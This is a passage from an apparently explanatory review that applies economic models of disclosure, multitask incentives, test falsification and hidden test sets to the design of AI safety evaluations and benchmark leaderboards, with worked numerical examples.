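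These results assume that developers are equally able and neutral about risk, and that a better result never brings a lower price. The proofs also compare only small changes in effort, which is enough when the cost of effort rises steeply. Under these conditions, and if results vary enough, the evaluator never needs a publication lottery like Xiao's. The form of the best policy also doesn't depend on buyers paying the full value of safety. If they pay only a fixed fraction of it, developers make less effort but the analysis stays the same. (Saeedi and Shourideh separately study effort that only inflates the result, which can justify censorship even in the standard case.)

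Saeedi and Shourideh suggest that the clustering of Airbnb ratings at the top resembles upper censorship and that Instacart's forgiveness of low ratings resembles lower censorship. They don't measure how effort changes the odds on either platform, so these examples are illustrations more than evidence.

### Work against rare severe failures

Safety work on AI may often resemble maintenance, though this is an inference, since Saeedi and Shourideh don't discuss AI. A developer that adds filters, searches for jailbreaks and fixes what it finds is mainly making the worst results less likely. It may also make the very best results less likely, for instance if the test also scores usefulness and a more cautious system refuses some harmless requests. In that case, the evaluator would best motivate the work by publishing failures in detail and giving all good results the same mark.

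Detail about failures matters, as this example shows. Suppose that a severe failure is worth 0, a minor failure 4, an ordinary result 8 and a spotless result 10, and that effort changes the probability of a severe failure from 0.1 to 0.02, of a minor failure from 0.2 to 0.18, of an ordinary result from 0.4 to 0.6, and of a spotless result from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Policy | Reward for effort |
|---|---|
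| Exact scores | 0.52 |
| Upper censorship: ordinary and spotless lumped | 0.77 |
| Pass/fail: severe and minor lumped as well | 0.49 |
| Lower censorship: only severe and minor lumped | 0.24 |

In this case, a developer's effort cuts severe failures by 80% but minor ones by only 10%. A pass/fail mark doesn't distinguish severe failures from minor ones, so a developer that has turned a likely severe failure into a minor one gets no credit for it.

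However, the inference doesn't hold for a simple count of failures, and many safety scores are close to that. Suppose a test has 100 independent prompts and safety work lowers the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The chance of no failures rises from 13% to 37%, the chance of one failure rises from 27% to 37%, and the chance of two falls from 27% to 18%. The chance of no failures rises by the largest proportion, so this is the standard case and exact scores are best. Results vary less after the work, but that alone doesn't make this a compressing case. Saeedi and Shourideh's link between falling variance and compression applies to families such as the normal and logistic distributions, and a count that can't go below zero behaves differently.

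Test data could show which case applies. A developer could train several versions of a model, randomly choose some for an extra round of safety work, and test every version on many fresh samples of prompts. The evaluator would then divide how often each result occurs with the extra work by how often it occurs without it. If this ratio keeps rising up to the best results, exact scores are the better policy. If it peaks at a lower result, upper censorship is better.

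Severe results are rare, so the experiment would need many test runs. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 runs in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The experiment would also need many versions, because runs of the same version share its quirks. Until someone collects such data, exact scores are the sensible default for failure counts, and the case for upper censorship is strongest for broader scores that safety work can lower at the top.

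### When users accept or reject

Boleslavsky and Kim show that exact disclosure always produces the most effort when there are only two possible results, for example when a system either does or doesn't cause a severe failure. The developer's incentive then depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and any less exact disclosure narrows that difference.

With more than two possible results, the best way to report them depends largely on what users can do with the information. Suppose results are worth 0, 4 or 10, users adopt a system if they expect it to be worth at least 5, and effort changes the probabilities of the three results from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. This is the standard case, so exact scores would be best if users paid according to expected value. But these users can only adopt or reject a system. With exact scores, they adopt only systems worth 10, and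 effort raises the probability of adoption by 0.1. If the evaluator instead passes systems worth 4 or 10, those that pass are worth about 6.6 on average, so users adopt all of them, and effort raises the probability of adoption by 0.2.

Boleslavsky and Kim's general rule is to pass the results that effort makes more likely and fail those it makes less likely. They assume that users will accept a system once they can rule out the worst result. Exact disclosure does equally well only if the users' own threshold matches the cutoff in this rule. The extra effort has a downside for users, because in this example they would have rejected four in seven of the systems they adopt if they had full information.

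The cut-off here is more lenient than the selector's own threshold, whereas Augias and Perez-Richet recommended a stricter one. In their model, candidates could reach a cut-off with certainty, and the selector wanted the best selection rather than the most effort. A procurement office that wants good purchases from today's suppliers should therefore be wary of a mark designed only to motivate developers.

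### Checking the work as well as the result

When a test result is an unreliable sign of effort, other information about the developer becomes more useful. *Moral Hazard, Certification, and Information Design* (Weksler and Zik) models an agent whose hidden effort gives it a chance of becoming competent, and who alone knows the cost of that effort. A principal can publish a signal about the cost before the agent chooses its effort, and an imperfect test later gives evidence of competence. For any test, the best signal reveals low costs exactly and lumps high costs together. This upper censorship applies to costs, so it doesn't support hiding good test results. The principal can achieve the same expected competence without knowing the cost by offering a menu of prices for the test, which may suit an evaluator that can't see developers' budgets.

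An evaluator can also inspect the work itself. The combined test of inputs and output described earlier comes from *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025). In that paper's model, ability and input fully determine output, so there is no noise. The main problem is that able developers pass an output test with less work than weaker ones, even though work by able developers would produce the most safety.

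An input test prevents coasting because everyone who passes must do the same work. But it sets no minimum for safety, so the value of a pass depends on which developers buyers believe will pass. If buyers believe that only weak developers pass, they pay little, and trying may not be worthwhile for any developer.

Suppose half of developers have an ability of 1 and the other half have an ability of 1.2. Safety equals ability times input, and an input of *e* costs the developer *e*²/2.

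| Requirement to pass | Weak developer's input | Able developer's input | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Input of 2.2, optimistic buyers | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.42 |
| Input of 2.2, pessimistic buyers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Safety of 2.49, or safety of 2.16 with input of 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.08 | 2.32 |

The last row is Camboni and Carnehl's combined test, called a step test. Because of the lower safety bar, even pessimistic buyers must value a pass at 2.16 or more. The higher bar is just low enough for the able developer to meet at that price. Once buyers realize that able developers will pass, they pay more, which makes it worthwhile for the weak developer to pass by the other route. The step test does less well than the input test does with optimistic buyers, but its result doesn't depend on optimism. Camboni and Carnehl show that the advantage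 of combining input and output holds with any number of grades.

For AI, this suggests that a process audit should supplement a minimum test result, not replace it. If the test is noisy, giving credit for verified work also protects a diligent developer from some bad luck, a benefit the model leaves out. But the model assumes that developers can hide work and can't fabricate it. It also assumes that the work improves the product, whereas a certificate such as ISO 9001 covers documented quality procedures and doesn't check the quality of the resulting product.

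eBay ran a large-scale version of this change in February 2016, when it rewrote the criteria for its Top Rated Seller badge. The old criteria counted poor ratings and buyer complaints, which could reflect a fussy customer or a slow courier. The new ones relied mainly on things sellers controlled, such as cancellations and whether tracking data showed that they had shipped on time. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers had improved on the newly emphasized measures six months later. Those just below the new threshold improved much more than those just above it, so the clearer target motivated sellers who had to catch up and gave others less reason to exceed it.

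In the published version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) caution that such data cover only part of what sellers do. Buyers valued the badge more in markets where the data agreed more closely with customers' own reports. An AI process audit has the same limitation, and its designers should start by finding out which kinds of safety work predict fewer failures in use.

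## Theory: when developers can pass the test without becoming safer

In the models so far, whatever raised a developer's expected result also made its system safer. A real developer may find it easier to game the test, for instance by training its system on prompts that resemble those in the test. Buyers would then see the same score as if the developer had made the system safer.

Economists treat this as a multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the exams covered. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina even gave her students answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom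 show that a reward for one task affects how people divide their attention among their tasks. If a task that is easy to measure competes for attention with one that is hard to measure, the best reward for the easily measured task may therefore be weak, or even zero.

### How strong the reward should be

Suppose a system's score is *a* + *g*, where *a* is real safety work and *g* is gaming. Safety work costs the developer *a*²/2 and gaming costs *κg*²/2, so a lower *κ* makes gaming cheaper. If each extra point earns *λ*, the developer increases each activity until another point would cost *λ*, which gives *a* = *λ* and *g* = *λ*/*κ*.

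If each unit of real safety is worth *V* to society and gaming is pure waste, the net benefit is

*Vλ* − *λ*²/2 − *λ*²/(2*κ*)

which is highest at *λ* = *Vκ*/(*κ* + 1). The table shows the results for *V* = 1.

| Cost of gaming | Best reward | Safety work | Gaming | Net benefit | Net benefit if the reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (*κ* = 4) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| Low (*κ* = 0.25) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | −1.5 |

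The full reward does almost as well as the best one when gaming is hard, but it does worse than no reward at all when gaming is easy. An evaluator can't set prices, but it could reduce the reward by publishing a random share *λ* of results, so that each extra point raises the expected price by only *λ*.

However, this argument holds only if the developer's spending on gaming counts as a loss. The amount of safety work equals *λ* whatever gaming costs, so an evaluator that cares only about real safety would choose the strongest possible reward and accept the spending on gaming. It has a reason to weaken the reward only if gaming misleads buyers or competes with safety work for the same staff and computing power. Neither happens in this example, because buyers who know *κ* can work out the amount of gaming and subtract it, and the costs of gaming and safety work are separate.

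### When both draw on the same staff

Suppose a developer has ten engineers to raise its test score. A month of one engineer's time adds two points if spent on real safety and three if spent on gaming the test. The developer assigns all ten to gaming, whether a point is worth a thousand dollars or a million, so halving the reward changes nothing. As long as the developer is trying to maximize its score, the evaluator can move engineers to real safety only by improving the test. If a month of gaming added only one point, for example, all ten would switch.

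The evaluator could also remove the reward altogether, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution to a similar problem. They ask why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. They answer that homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. A contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. A bonus for speed would draw all of that effort into speed, so it is best to offer none if the job is worthless without care.

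AI developers do some safety work for reasons unrelated to test scores, such as legal liability or their employees' convictions. A test that is easy to game could pull people away from that work, so for a developer with a serious safety programme, a bad public test could be worse than none. Boleslavsky and Kim's conclusion that disclosing nothing leads to no effort depends on the assumption that nobody works without a reward.

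Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend assigning easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An evaluator can't reorganize a developer's staff, but a developer could protect its safety research by giving it a team and a budget that don't depend on benchmark results.

### Which end of the scale to censor

A disclosure policy can discourage gaming more than safety work, but only if the two activities affect results differently. Saeedi and Shourideh study this problem and call gaming "window dressing". If the score is safety work (*a*) plus gaming (*g*) plus random noise, both activities shift the whole range of results in the same way, so no disclosure policy can discourage one more than the other.

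Now suppose that gaming is risky. If a developer trains its model on guesses about secret test prompts, the model does very well if they are right but may do worse than before if they are wrong. Results are normally distributed, and the price rises by one for each point of the exact score. One unit of either activity raises the average result by one point, but a unit of gaming also raises the standard deviation by one. The table shows how much a small increase in each activity earns per unit.

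| Policy | Safety work | Gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 1 | 1 |
| Top half of results lumped | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Bottom half of results lumped | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Lumping the top half of scores together reduces the reward for safety work by 18% and the reward for gaming by 58%, because a lucky guess no longer earns extra reward. Lumping the bottom half together protects developers whose guesses fail, so gaming is rewarded more than safety work. If gaming instead adds points reliably, as a blanket refusal rule might, and real safety research has uncertain results, these effects swap and lumping the bottom half (lower censorship) is the better choice.

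Saeedi and Shourideh prove more generally that if results become steadily more or steadily less informative about safety work relative to gaming as they rise, the policy that maximizes welfare censors one end of the scale. This holds even in the standard case, where exact scores would be best if all effort were useful, because the evaluator now wants to encourage safety work and discourage gaming.

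For normal and similar distributions, which end the evaluator should censor depends on two comparisons. When gaming is the easier way to raise the average, the evaluator should censor the top if gaming adds more spread per point than safety work does, and the bottom if it adds less. The advice reverses when safety work is the easier way, at the levels of effort the evaluator is aiming for.

An evaluator could train several copies of a model to game its test, using guessed prompts, give other copies real safety training, and compare how much the scores vary within each group. Without such evidence, it could easily withhold detail about scores at the wrong end of the scale and reward the behaviour it wanted to prevent.

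### A pass mark above the true requirement

Some developers may fake a result outright. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use the example of defeat devices, software that reduces a car's emissions only during tests. In their model, a system's true quality is fixed, but the developer can secretly make the test measure a different quality, at a cost that rises with the size of the difference. The evaluator wants to approve only systems that meet its true requirement.

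Suppose true safety runs from −3 to 3 and the requirement is 0. Approval is worth 1 to a developer, and faking costs 0.5 for each unit between the true level and the faked one. If the pass mark is also 0, a developer can profitably fake a pass for any system between −2 and 0. If the mark is 2, faking a pass for a system below 0 costs more than 1, so its developer doesn't try. For a system between 0 and 2, faking a pass costs no more than 1, so its developer can still get it approved. The evaluator then approves exactly the systems that meet the true requirement.

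Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The pass mark has to exceed the requirement because developers will fake part of their score, and it has to be high enough that only developers with adequate systems find it worthwhile to fake the rest. The drawback is that these developers have to fake too. One whose system is at 0.5 spends 0.75 on making it appear to be at 2.

If faking costs 0.2 per unit, no pass mark on this scale is high enough, because a system at 0 can reach the top for 0.6. When systems are evenly spread, the best test sets the mark at 3 but sometimes approves systems that score below it. A system at −1 would gain 0.2 by faking a 3 (approval is worth 1 and faking costs 0.8), so a 20% chance of approval without faking is enough to deter it. The evaluator knowingly approves some unsafe systems because otherwise every system above −2 would pass. When faking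 costs still less, even systems at the pass mark must sometimes fail.

An evaluator would struggle to defend deliberately approving unsafe systems when the hazard is severe. Deterring faking is more attractive, and a penalty such as MLCommons' permanent ban does this if developers expect to be caught. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that tests improve if the evaluator can detect how much a developer has faked and mark down its result accordingly. If faking takes no effort and carries no penalty, the evaluator can get useful information only by detecting it.

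Asking developers about themselves may add little. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) find that in several leading settings the best approval rule uses only the submitted score and ignores claims that can be freely invented.

Testing more intensively also has limits. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a principal who tests an agent on probation until deciding whether to hire or fire it. A bad agent can pay to imitate a good one, and to deter this, the principal must limit how much it tests at any moment. A principal who can commit in advance keeps the test the same throughout probation, even when almost certain whether the agent is good.

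### Giving less weight to scores that developers can inflate

Buyers can correct for gaming if every developer does the same amount, but not if some game more than others and buyers can't tell which. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this with a score of

*x* = *η* + *βγ*

where *η* is true quality, *γ* is the developer's gaming ability and *β* is the weight that decisions place on the score. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile and the score less informative.

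In the paper's main numerical example, quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If buyers correct for average inflation and give the score a weight of *β*, the mean squared error of their decisions is (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term comes from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second from differences in gaming. A buyer who ignores gaming sets *β* = 1 and has an error of 1, the same as a buyer who ignores the score. Buyers who keep re-estimating the relationship as developers adapt settle at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The weight that minimizes the error is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

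That lower weight is hard to maintain. Once developers game less, the score becomes more reliable, and buyers would do better in the short run by raising the weight to 0.74. In a competitive market, a buyer who kept the lower weight would make worse decisions than its rivals. An evaluator can solve this by building the lower weight into the score it publishes.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) analyses an intermediary that combines several features into one score. The most accurate score underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others so that the score remains correct on average. The receiver prefers this score to full disclosure, because if it saw every feature it could react too strongly to the ones that are easy to distort. An AI evaluator might give little weight to published practice prompts and more to attacks by outside experts. It would then have to withhold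 the separate results, because buyers who saw them could apply their own weights. Publishing grades for each hazard, as MLCommons does, has this drawback, although a buyer worried about one hazard needs that breakdown.

The goal in both papers is accurate decisions, but a lower weight also weakens the reward for real work. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result could reverse if the designer wants to encourage effort. Deliberate under-weighting therefore suits an evaluator that mainly wants to inform users, while one that mainly wants safer systems has to weigh the lost effort against the gain in accuracy.

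### Which benchmark items should count most

A benchmark usually averages many items with equal weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to ask what the weights should be when developers respond to them. For a single item, the best weight is

*v* = *wx*/(*x* + *rs*)

where *w* is the social value of improvement, *x* is how easily the developer can improve, *s* is the variance of the result and *r* is the developer's aversion to risk. Noise reduces the best weight because a cautious developer dislikes spending money on an improvement that may not show up in its score.

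With *w* and *x* equal to 1 and *rs* equal to 0.25, the best weight is 0.8, the same as the best reward in the gaming example with *κ* = 4. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already pointed out that noise and wasteful manipulation can weaken the best reward in exactly the same way. With many items, the formula also accounts for work on one item that improves others:

*v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*

Here *v* and *w* are lists of weights and social values, *M* describes how easily the developer can improve the items together, and Σ describes their noise.

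Haupt and colleagues then estimated stand-ins for the three criteria, using items from OLMES, a standard collection of language-model benchmarks:

- For welfare, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to automate or assist with, and had a language model match the benchmark items to types of work.
- For improvability, they compared versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, and estimated what each kind of training cost.
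- For variance, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting conditions.

Few items matched work in which workers welcomed both automation and assistance, and such work made up only 6% of matches when weighted by workers' wish for automation. Every mathematics item scored lower on workers' preferences than at least one general-knowledge item. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half the items, while pretraining was the cheapest for only 14%. Items best improved through pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those best improved through fine-tuning, so weighting all items equally could steer developers towards quick fixes. HellaSwag, a benchmark with wrong answers designed to fool models, was still about three times as noisy as the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU after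 adjustment for difficulty.

These findings don't provide weights for a safety benchmark. The welfare measure leaves out harm to the public, the AI models are far smaller than today's leading systems, and Haupt and colleagues did not calculate final weights. Their theoretical model also treats each item's score as valuable in itself, so an evaluator would have to give a low *w* to any item that developers can improve mainly by gaming. But a safety evaluator could adapt the method by estimating how much harm each type of failure causes and how easily developers can suppress it, then checking whether an equally weighted average rewards them mostly for fixing trivial failures.

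### Testing together or in sequence

An evaluator with two requirements also has to decide whether to test them together. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) compares agents who only fake their attributes with agents who really change them. The evaluator in the paper wants to approve as many qualified agents as possible without approving any unqualified ones.

If developers really change their systems, an evaluator with two requirements should use its true requirements as the test standards and test both at the same time. Suppose a chatbot must refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones. With separate tests in a known order, a developer could make the chatbot very cautious for the first test and then loosen it for the second, without any version ever meeting both requirements. Testing one fixed version on both prevents this. Under mild conditions, testing in a random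 order can work as well, because a developer that doesn't know which test comes first may prefer to prepare for both.

If agents only fake, the best policy is almost the reverse. It sets standards stricter than the true requirements and gives the tests in a fixed order. As with the raised pass mark, strict standards keep out unqualified agents but also make qualified ones fake. Taking the tests one at a time makes faking easier for qualified agents, because they never have to appear to meet both strict standards at once.

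AI developers can do both, and an evaluator may not know which to expect. Combining strict standards with simultaneous tests is the cautious choice. It rejects more good systems than necessary, but it lets no bad ones through if the standards are strict enough to make faking unprofitable for unqualified developers.

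## Theory: how much of the test to reveal in advance

An evaluator can also discourage gaming by hiding the test's exact contents from developers. But secrecy changes their incentive to do real safety work too. Economists were studying this trade-off long before AI benchmarks existed.

### Announced and unannounced tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compared high-stakes school tests to police patrols on a road. Drivers who know where the police are slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they slow down everywhere when the risk of a fine is high enough, and otherwise they speed everywhere.

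The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, the evaluator can test only 20 of them, and each failure on a tested hazard costs the developer $10 million in sales. If the evaluator announces which 20 it will test, the developer fixes those and ignores the rest. If the evaluator picks the 20 at random and keeps them secret, each unfixed hazard costs the developer $2 million on average. The developer then fixes all 100 if each fix costs $1 million, but if each fix costs $4 million, it fixes none.

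Lazear concludes that a school should announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and keep the standard vaguer for more able students. An AI evaluator usually has to set one policy for every developer, but it could compromise by announcing a shortlist of 50 hazards and drawing the 20 it tests from that list. Each unfixed hazard on the list then costs a developer $4 million on average, just enough to make fixing it worthwhile for the high-cost developer.

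| Policy | Fixed by low-cost developer | Fixed by high-cost developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Draw from a shortlist of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Draw secretly from all 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

If the two kinds of developer are equally common, the shortlist gives the same average as full secrecy and a much higher minimum. Full secrecy works better if the evaluator can test more hazards or if buyers punish failures more heavily, because either change raises the expected penalty for leaving a hazard unfixed.

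### Hiding the weights of a score

In that example, the developer decides about each hazard separately. If hazards compete for the same engineers, uncertainty about the test may not make the developer spread them across hazards. Suppose a developer has ten engineers, each of whom can add 1.1 points on hazard A or 1 point on hazard B, and the evaluator will toss a coin afterwards to decide which hazard counts. With all ten on A, the developer scores 11 or 0, an average of 5.5. With five on each, it scores 5.5 or 5, an average of 5.25. A developer that cares only about its average score puts everyone on A, though a cautious one may accept an average a quarter of a point lower to avoid the risk of scoring zero.

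*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this trade-off by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. An agent knows which of two tasks it finds easier, but the principal doesn't. The principal can announce how much each task will count or commit to choosing at random between two sets of weights. If it announces the weights and rewards each task in proportion to performance, it can't get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a menu of contracts. Random weights lead a risk-averse agent to balance its work across the tasks as insurance. But they also expose the agent to more risk, so the principal has to compensate it.

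Ederer and colleagues find that announced weights are better in any of these situations:

- The agent has no private knowledge about which task is easier.
- The agent isn't cautious enough for random weights to make it work on both tasks.
- The principal doesn't have much need for balanced effort.

They also prove that random weights can beat every announced scheme of this kind in three settings:

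- The agent finds the two tasks almost equally easy.
- The agent is very averse to risk and the results contain little noise.
- The noise in the two results is small or strongly correlated.

AI safety often requires balanced work across hazards, and developers know better than evaluators which hazards are easy for them to reduce. The condition that developers are risk-averse is more doubtful. A start-up about to raise money may fear a single bad score, but a large company with many products may not. Hiding the weights would then do little to make that company balance its work.

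Ederer and colleagues trace the basic idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examination would cover.

### When secrecy discourages useful work

Secrecy can also make developers too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) study bank stress tests, in which a regulator uses models to estimate whether a bank would have enough capital in a crisis. Banks game the models if the regulator reveals them, but if it keeps them secret, banks may avoid socially valuable investments for fear of failing.

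The regulator can correct this by making the test easier, but revealing something may still be worthwhile, for example if banks are keen to take risks or capital shortfalls aren't very costly. In an earlier draft, Leitner and Williams (2017) showed that complete secrecy is not the best policy when the regulator is uncertain enough about the banks' characteristics, even if it can choose the pass mark. This is plausible because a mark that reassures one bank may be far too easy for another. The US Federal Reserve has chosen partial disclosure, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

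For an AI developer, the equivalent of a forgone investment might be a useful answer that its chatbot refuses to give. Suppose answering detailed questions about drug doses is worth $3 million to the developer, but it sees a 20% chance that a hidden test will treat such answers as violations and fail the system. If failing costs $20 million, the expected loss from answering is $4 million, so the developer blocks the answers. The evaluator could prevent this by announcing that it accepts accurate answers about doses. A lower pass mark might also reassure the developer, but it would let through systems with real failures. So an evaluator that hides its prompts still has good reason to publish what it counts as a violation.

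### Drawing tasks from a hidden set

An evaluator can't test for a hazard that it doesn't know about, although the developer may know about it from its own private tests. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), ask how an evaluator in this position can still motivate broad work. Their evaluation game has three steps:

1. The evaluator announces how it will score models and how it will choose tasks.
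2. The developer chooses its model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score.

Each task *f* in the full set *F* has a social importance *μ*(*f*), which could be measured by how often the task comes up in use. The evaluator wants the highest average performance weighted by importance, while the developer wants the highest published score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, performance on other tasks doesn't affect the score, so the developer has no reason to work on them. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set that leaves something out, there are omitted tasks and importance weights for which the developer's choice is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, and the loss may be small if work on the published tasks also improves performance on the others. Keeping individual prompts secret doesn't solve the problem, because a developer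 that knows the task types can still specialize in them.

Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set and uses performance on it as the score. A developer that maximizes its expected score weights each task by how likely it thinks the task is to appear.

Suppose four hazards are equally important, but the evaluator can test only two. Performance on each hazard is the square root of the share of staff working on it, so extra staff help less and less.

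| Chance the developer gives each hazard | Share of staff on each | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0, 0 (published test) | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 47%, 47%, 3%, 3% | 0.43 |
| 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% | 0.49 |
| 25% each | 25% each | 0.50 |

This developer is indifferent to risk, unlike the one in Ederer and colleagues' model. It spreads its staff across hazards only because progress on each one gets harder as more staff work on it.

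The evaluator in the example can test only two hazards, whether or not it publishes them. The developer works on the other two only because it wrongly thinks they might be on the test, so the policy depends on developers overestimating what the evaluator knows. The policy also won't make a developer prepare for a hazard it has never heard of.

Truong and colleagues limit the possible loss in terms of the developer's beliefs:

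loss ≤ 4*B* · TV(*μ*, *π*)

*π* is the set of probabilities the developer assigns to the tasks, and *B* is the largest difference in performance that any two models can have on one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between *μ* and *π*. In the third row of the table, TV is 0.1 and *B* is 1, so the loss can't exceed 0.4, though the actual loss is only about 0.01. The bound is uninformative once TV reaches 0.25, because no loss can exceed *B*.

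### Leakage and renewal

A score based on one task is too noisy for a useful leaderboard. If performance varies across tasks with standard deviation *σ*, the average score on *k* randomly chosen tasks has a variance of about *σ*²/*k* when the hidden set is large. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round, so using more tasks to make the score more precise also reveals more of the test.

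Suppose the developer starts with beliefs that match social importance. After seeing *m* tasks, it puts a weight of *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) on what it has seen and the rest on its original view, where |*F*| is the number of tasks that matter. If 400 tasks matter, the weight on past tests after ten rounds is 9% with four tasks per round and 44% with 32. If the hidden set covers only some of the tasks that matter, the developer gradually learns which ones it can ignore.

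The evaluator can counter this by adding tasks from areas it has neglected. In the model, the evaluator finds one gap each round, is more likely to find a larger gap, and moves a share *ρ* of the test's weight to tasks near it. It could find gaps through user complaints, incident reports, or a review of which languages or kinds of reasoning the test covers. New prompts of the same kind wouldn't have this effect, because the developer would already know the mix of tasks.

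Renewal makes the test more representative. At a *ρ* of 0.1, the original bias halves in about seven rounds, although some error remains if each correction covers only a narrow area. Renewal also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date. The developer gains *k* observations per round and loses a share *ρ* of its old ones, so its useful observations level off at *k*/*ρ*.

### How many tasks to use each round

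Putting *k*/*ρ* in place of *m* gives a long-run leakage of *k*/(*ρ*|*F*| + *k*). Truong and colleagues add this to the variance to get a cost per round of

*L*(*k*) = *σ*²/*k* + *k*/(*ρ*|*F*| + *k*)

The cost is lowest where one more task reduces noise by as much as it increases leakage:

*σ*²/*k*² = *ρ*|*F*|/(*ρ*|*F*| + *k*)²

Taking square roots and solving for *k* gives

*k*\* = *σρ*|*F*|/(√(*ρ*|*F*|) − *σ*)

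provided that *ρ*|*F*| is greater than *σ*². If it isn't, renewal is too slow to be worth protecting, and the evaluator should use as many tasks as it can.

For a *σ* of 0.5 and 400 tasks, the best number is about 3.4 when *ρ* is 0.1 and 4.7 when *ρ* is 0.2. Faster renewal lets the evaluator reveal more, because each revealed task is useful to the developer for less time. The costs at the slower rate are as follows:

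| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 3.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

A task here can be a whole set of prompts about one hazard, so the result doesn't limit an evaluator to three or four prompts. If each task is a large set, scores probably vary less from task to task, and the best number of tasks falls further. It is about 1.3 when *σ* is 0.2.

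The formula also arbitrarily gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of leakage. If variance had four times the weight, the best number at the slower rate would rise from 3.4 to 7.5. An evaluator that licenses systems might care a great deal about variance, since an unlucky draw could keep a safe product off the market.

### A simulation with MMLU-Pro

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical model to describe the questions in terms of eight underlying skills and drew a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of four hidden skills, while the developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

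Publishing more of the test tasks didn't overcome the evaluator's bias towards the skills it knew. When the tasks were instead drawn at random and kept hidden, a developer that knew about nearly all the skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. A developer with only the broad knowledge or only the samples still fell well short.

The researchers then ran the game for 200 rounds. Without renewal, the developer drifted further from what society wanted, and it drifted faster when each round revealed more tasks. With renewal, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and renewing them slowly. Truong and colleagues point out that many public benchmarks operate this way.

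The simulation supports these broad patterns better than it supports the formula for *k*\*. In one comparison, the formula gave 9.7 tasks per round at a *ρ* of 0.01 and 11.5 at a *ρ* of 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulation were 3 and 34. The error at a *ρ* of 0.1 was less serious than it looks, because the cost changed little over a wide range of task numbers. The comparison also used a *σ* of about 1.4, although scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

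The simulated developers behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulation can't show whether real developers would. It also measured general skills instead of safety. Renewal may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, Stanford's public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Before relying on a hidden draw, an evaluator would need to find out what developers expect it to test and how quickly it can add new kinds of task.

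### Tuning every model before the test

The opposite approach is to reveal the task and give every model the same preparation for it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a leaderboard whose rewards depend on rank. Each developer's model has an underlying quality that the designer can't see. Developers can raise their scores by training on similar tasks, but each extra round of training helps less.

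Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, first place is worth 10 more than second, and B's developer can overtake A by spending 1 on extra training. If neither developer trains for the benchmark, B's developer has a reason to start. A's developer then has a reason to spend a little more to regain first place. If B's developer gives up, it saves money by not training at all. A's developer then no longer needs its extra training, but if it cuts back, B's developer can overtake it again.

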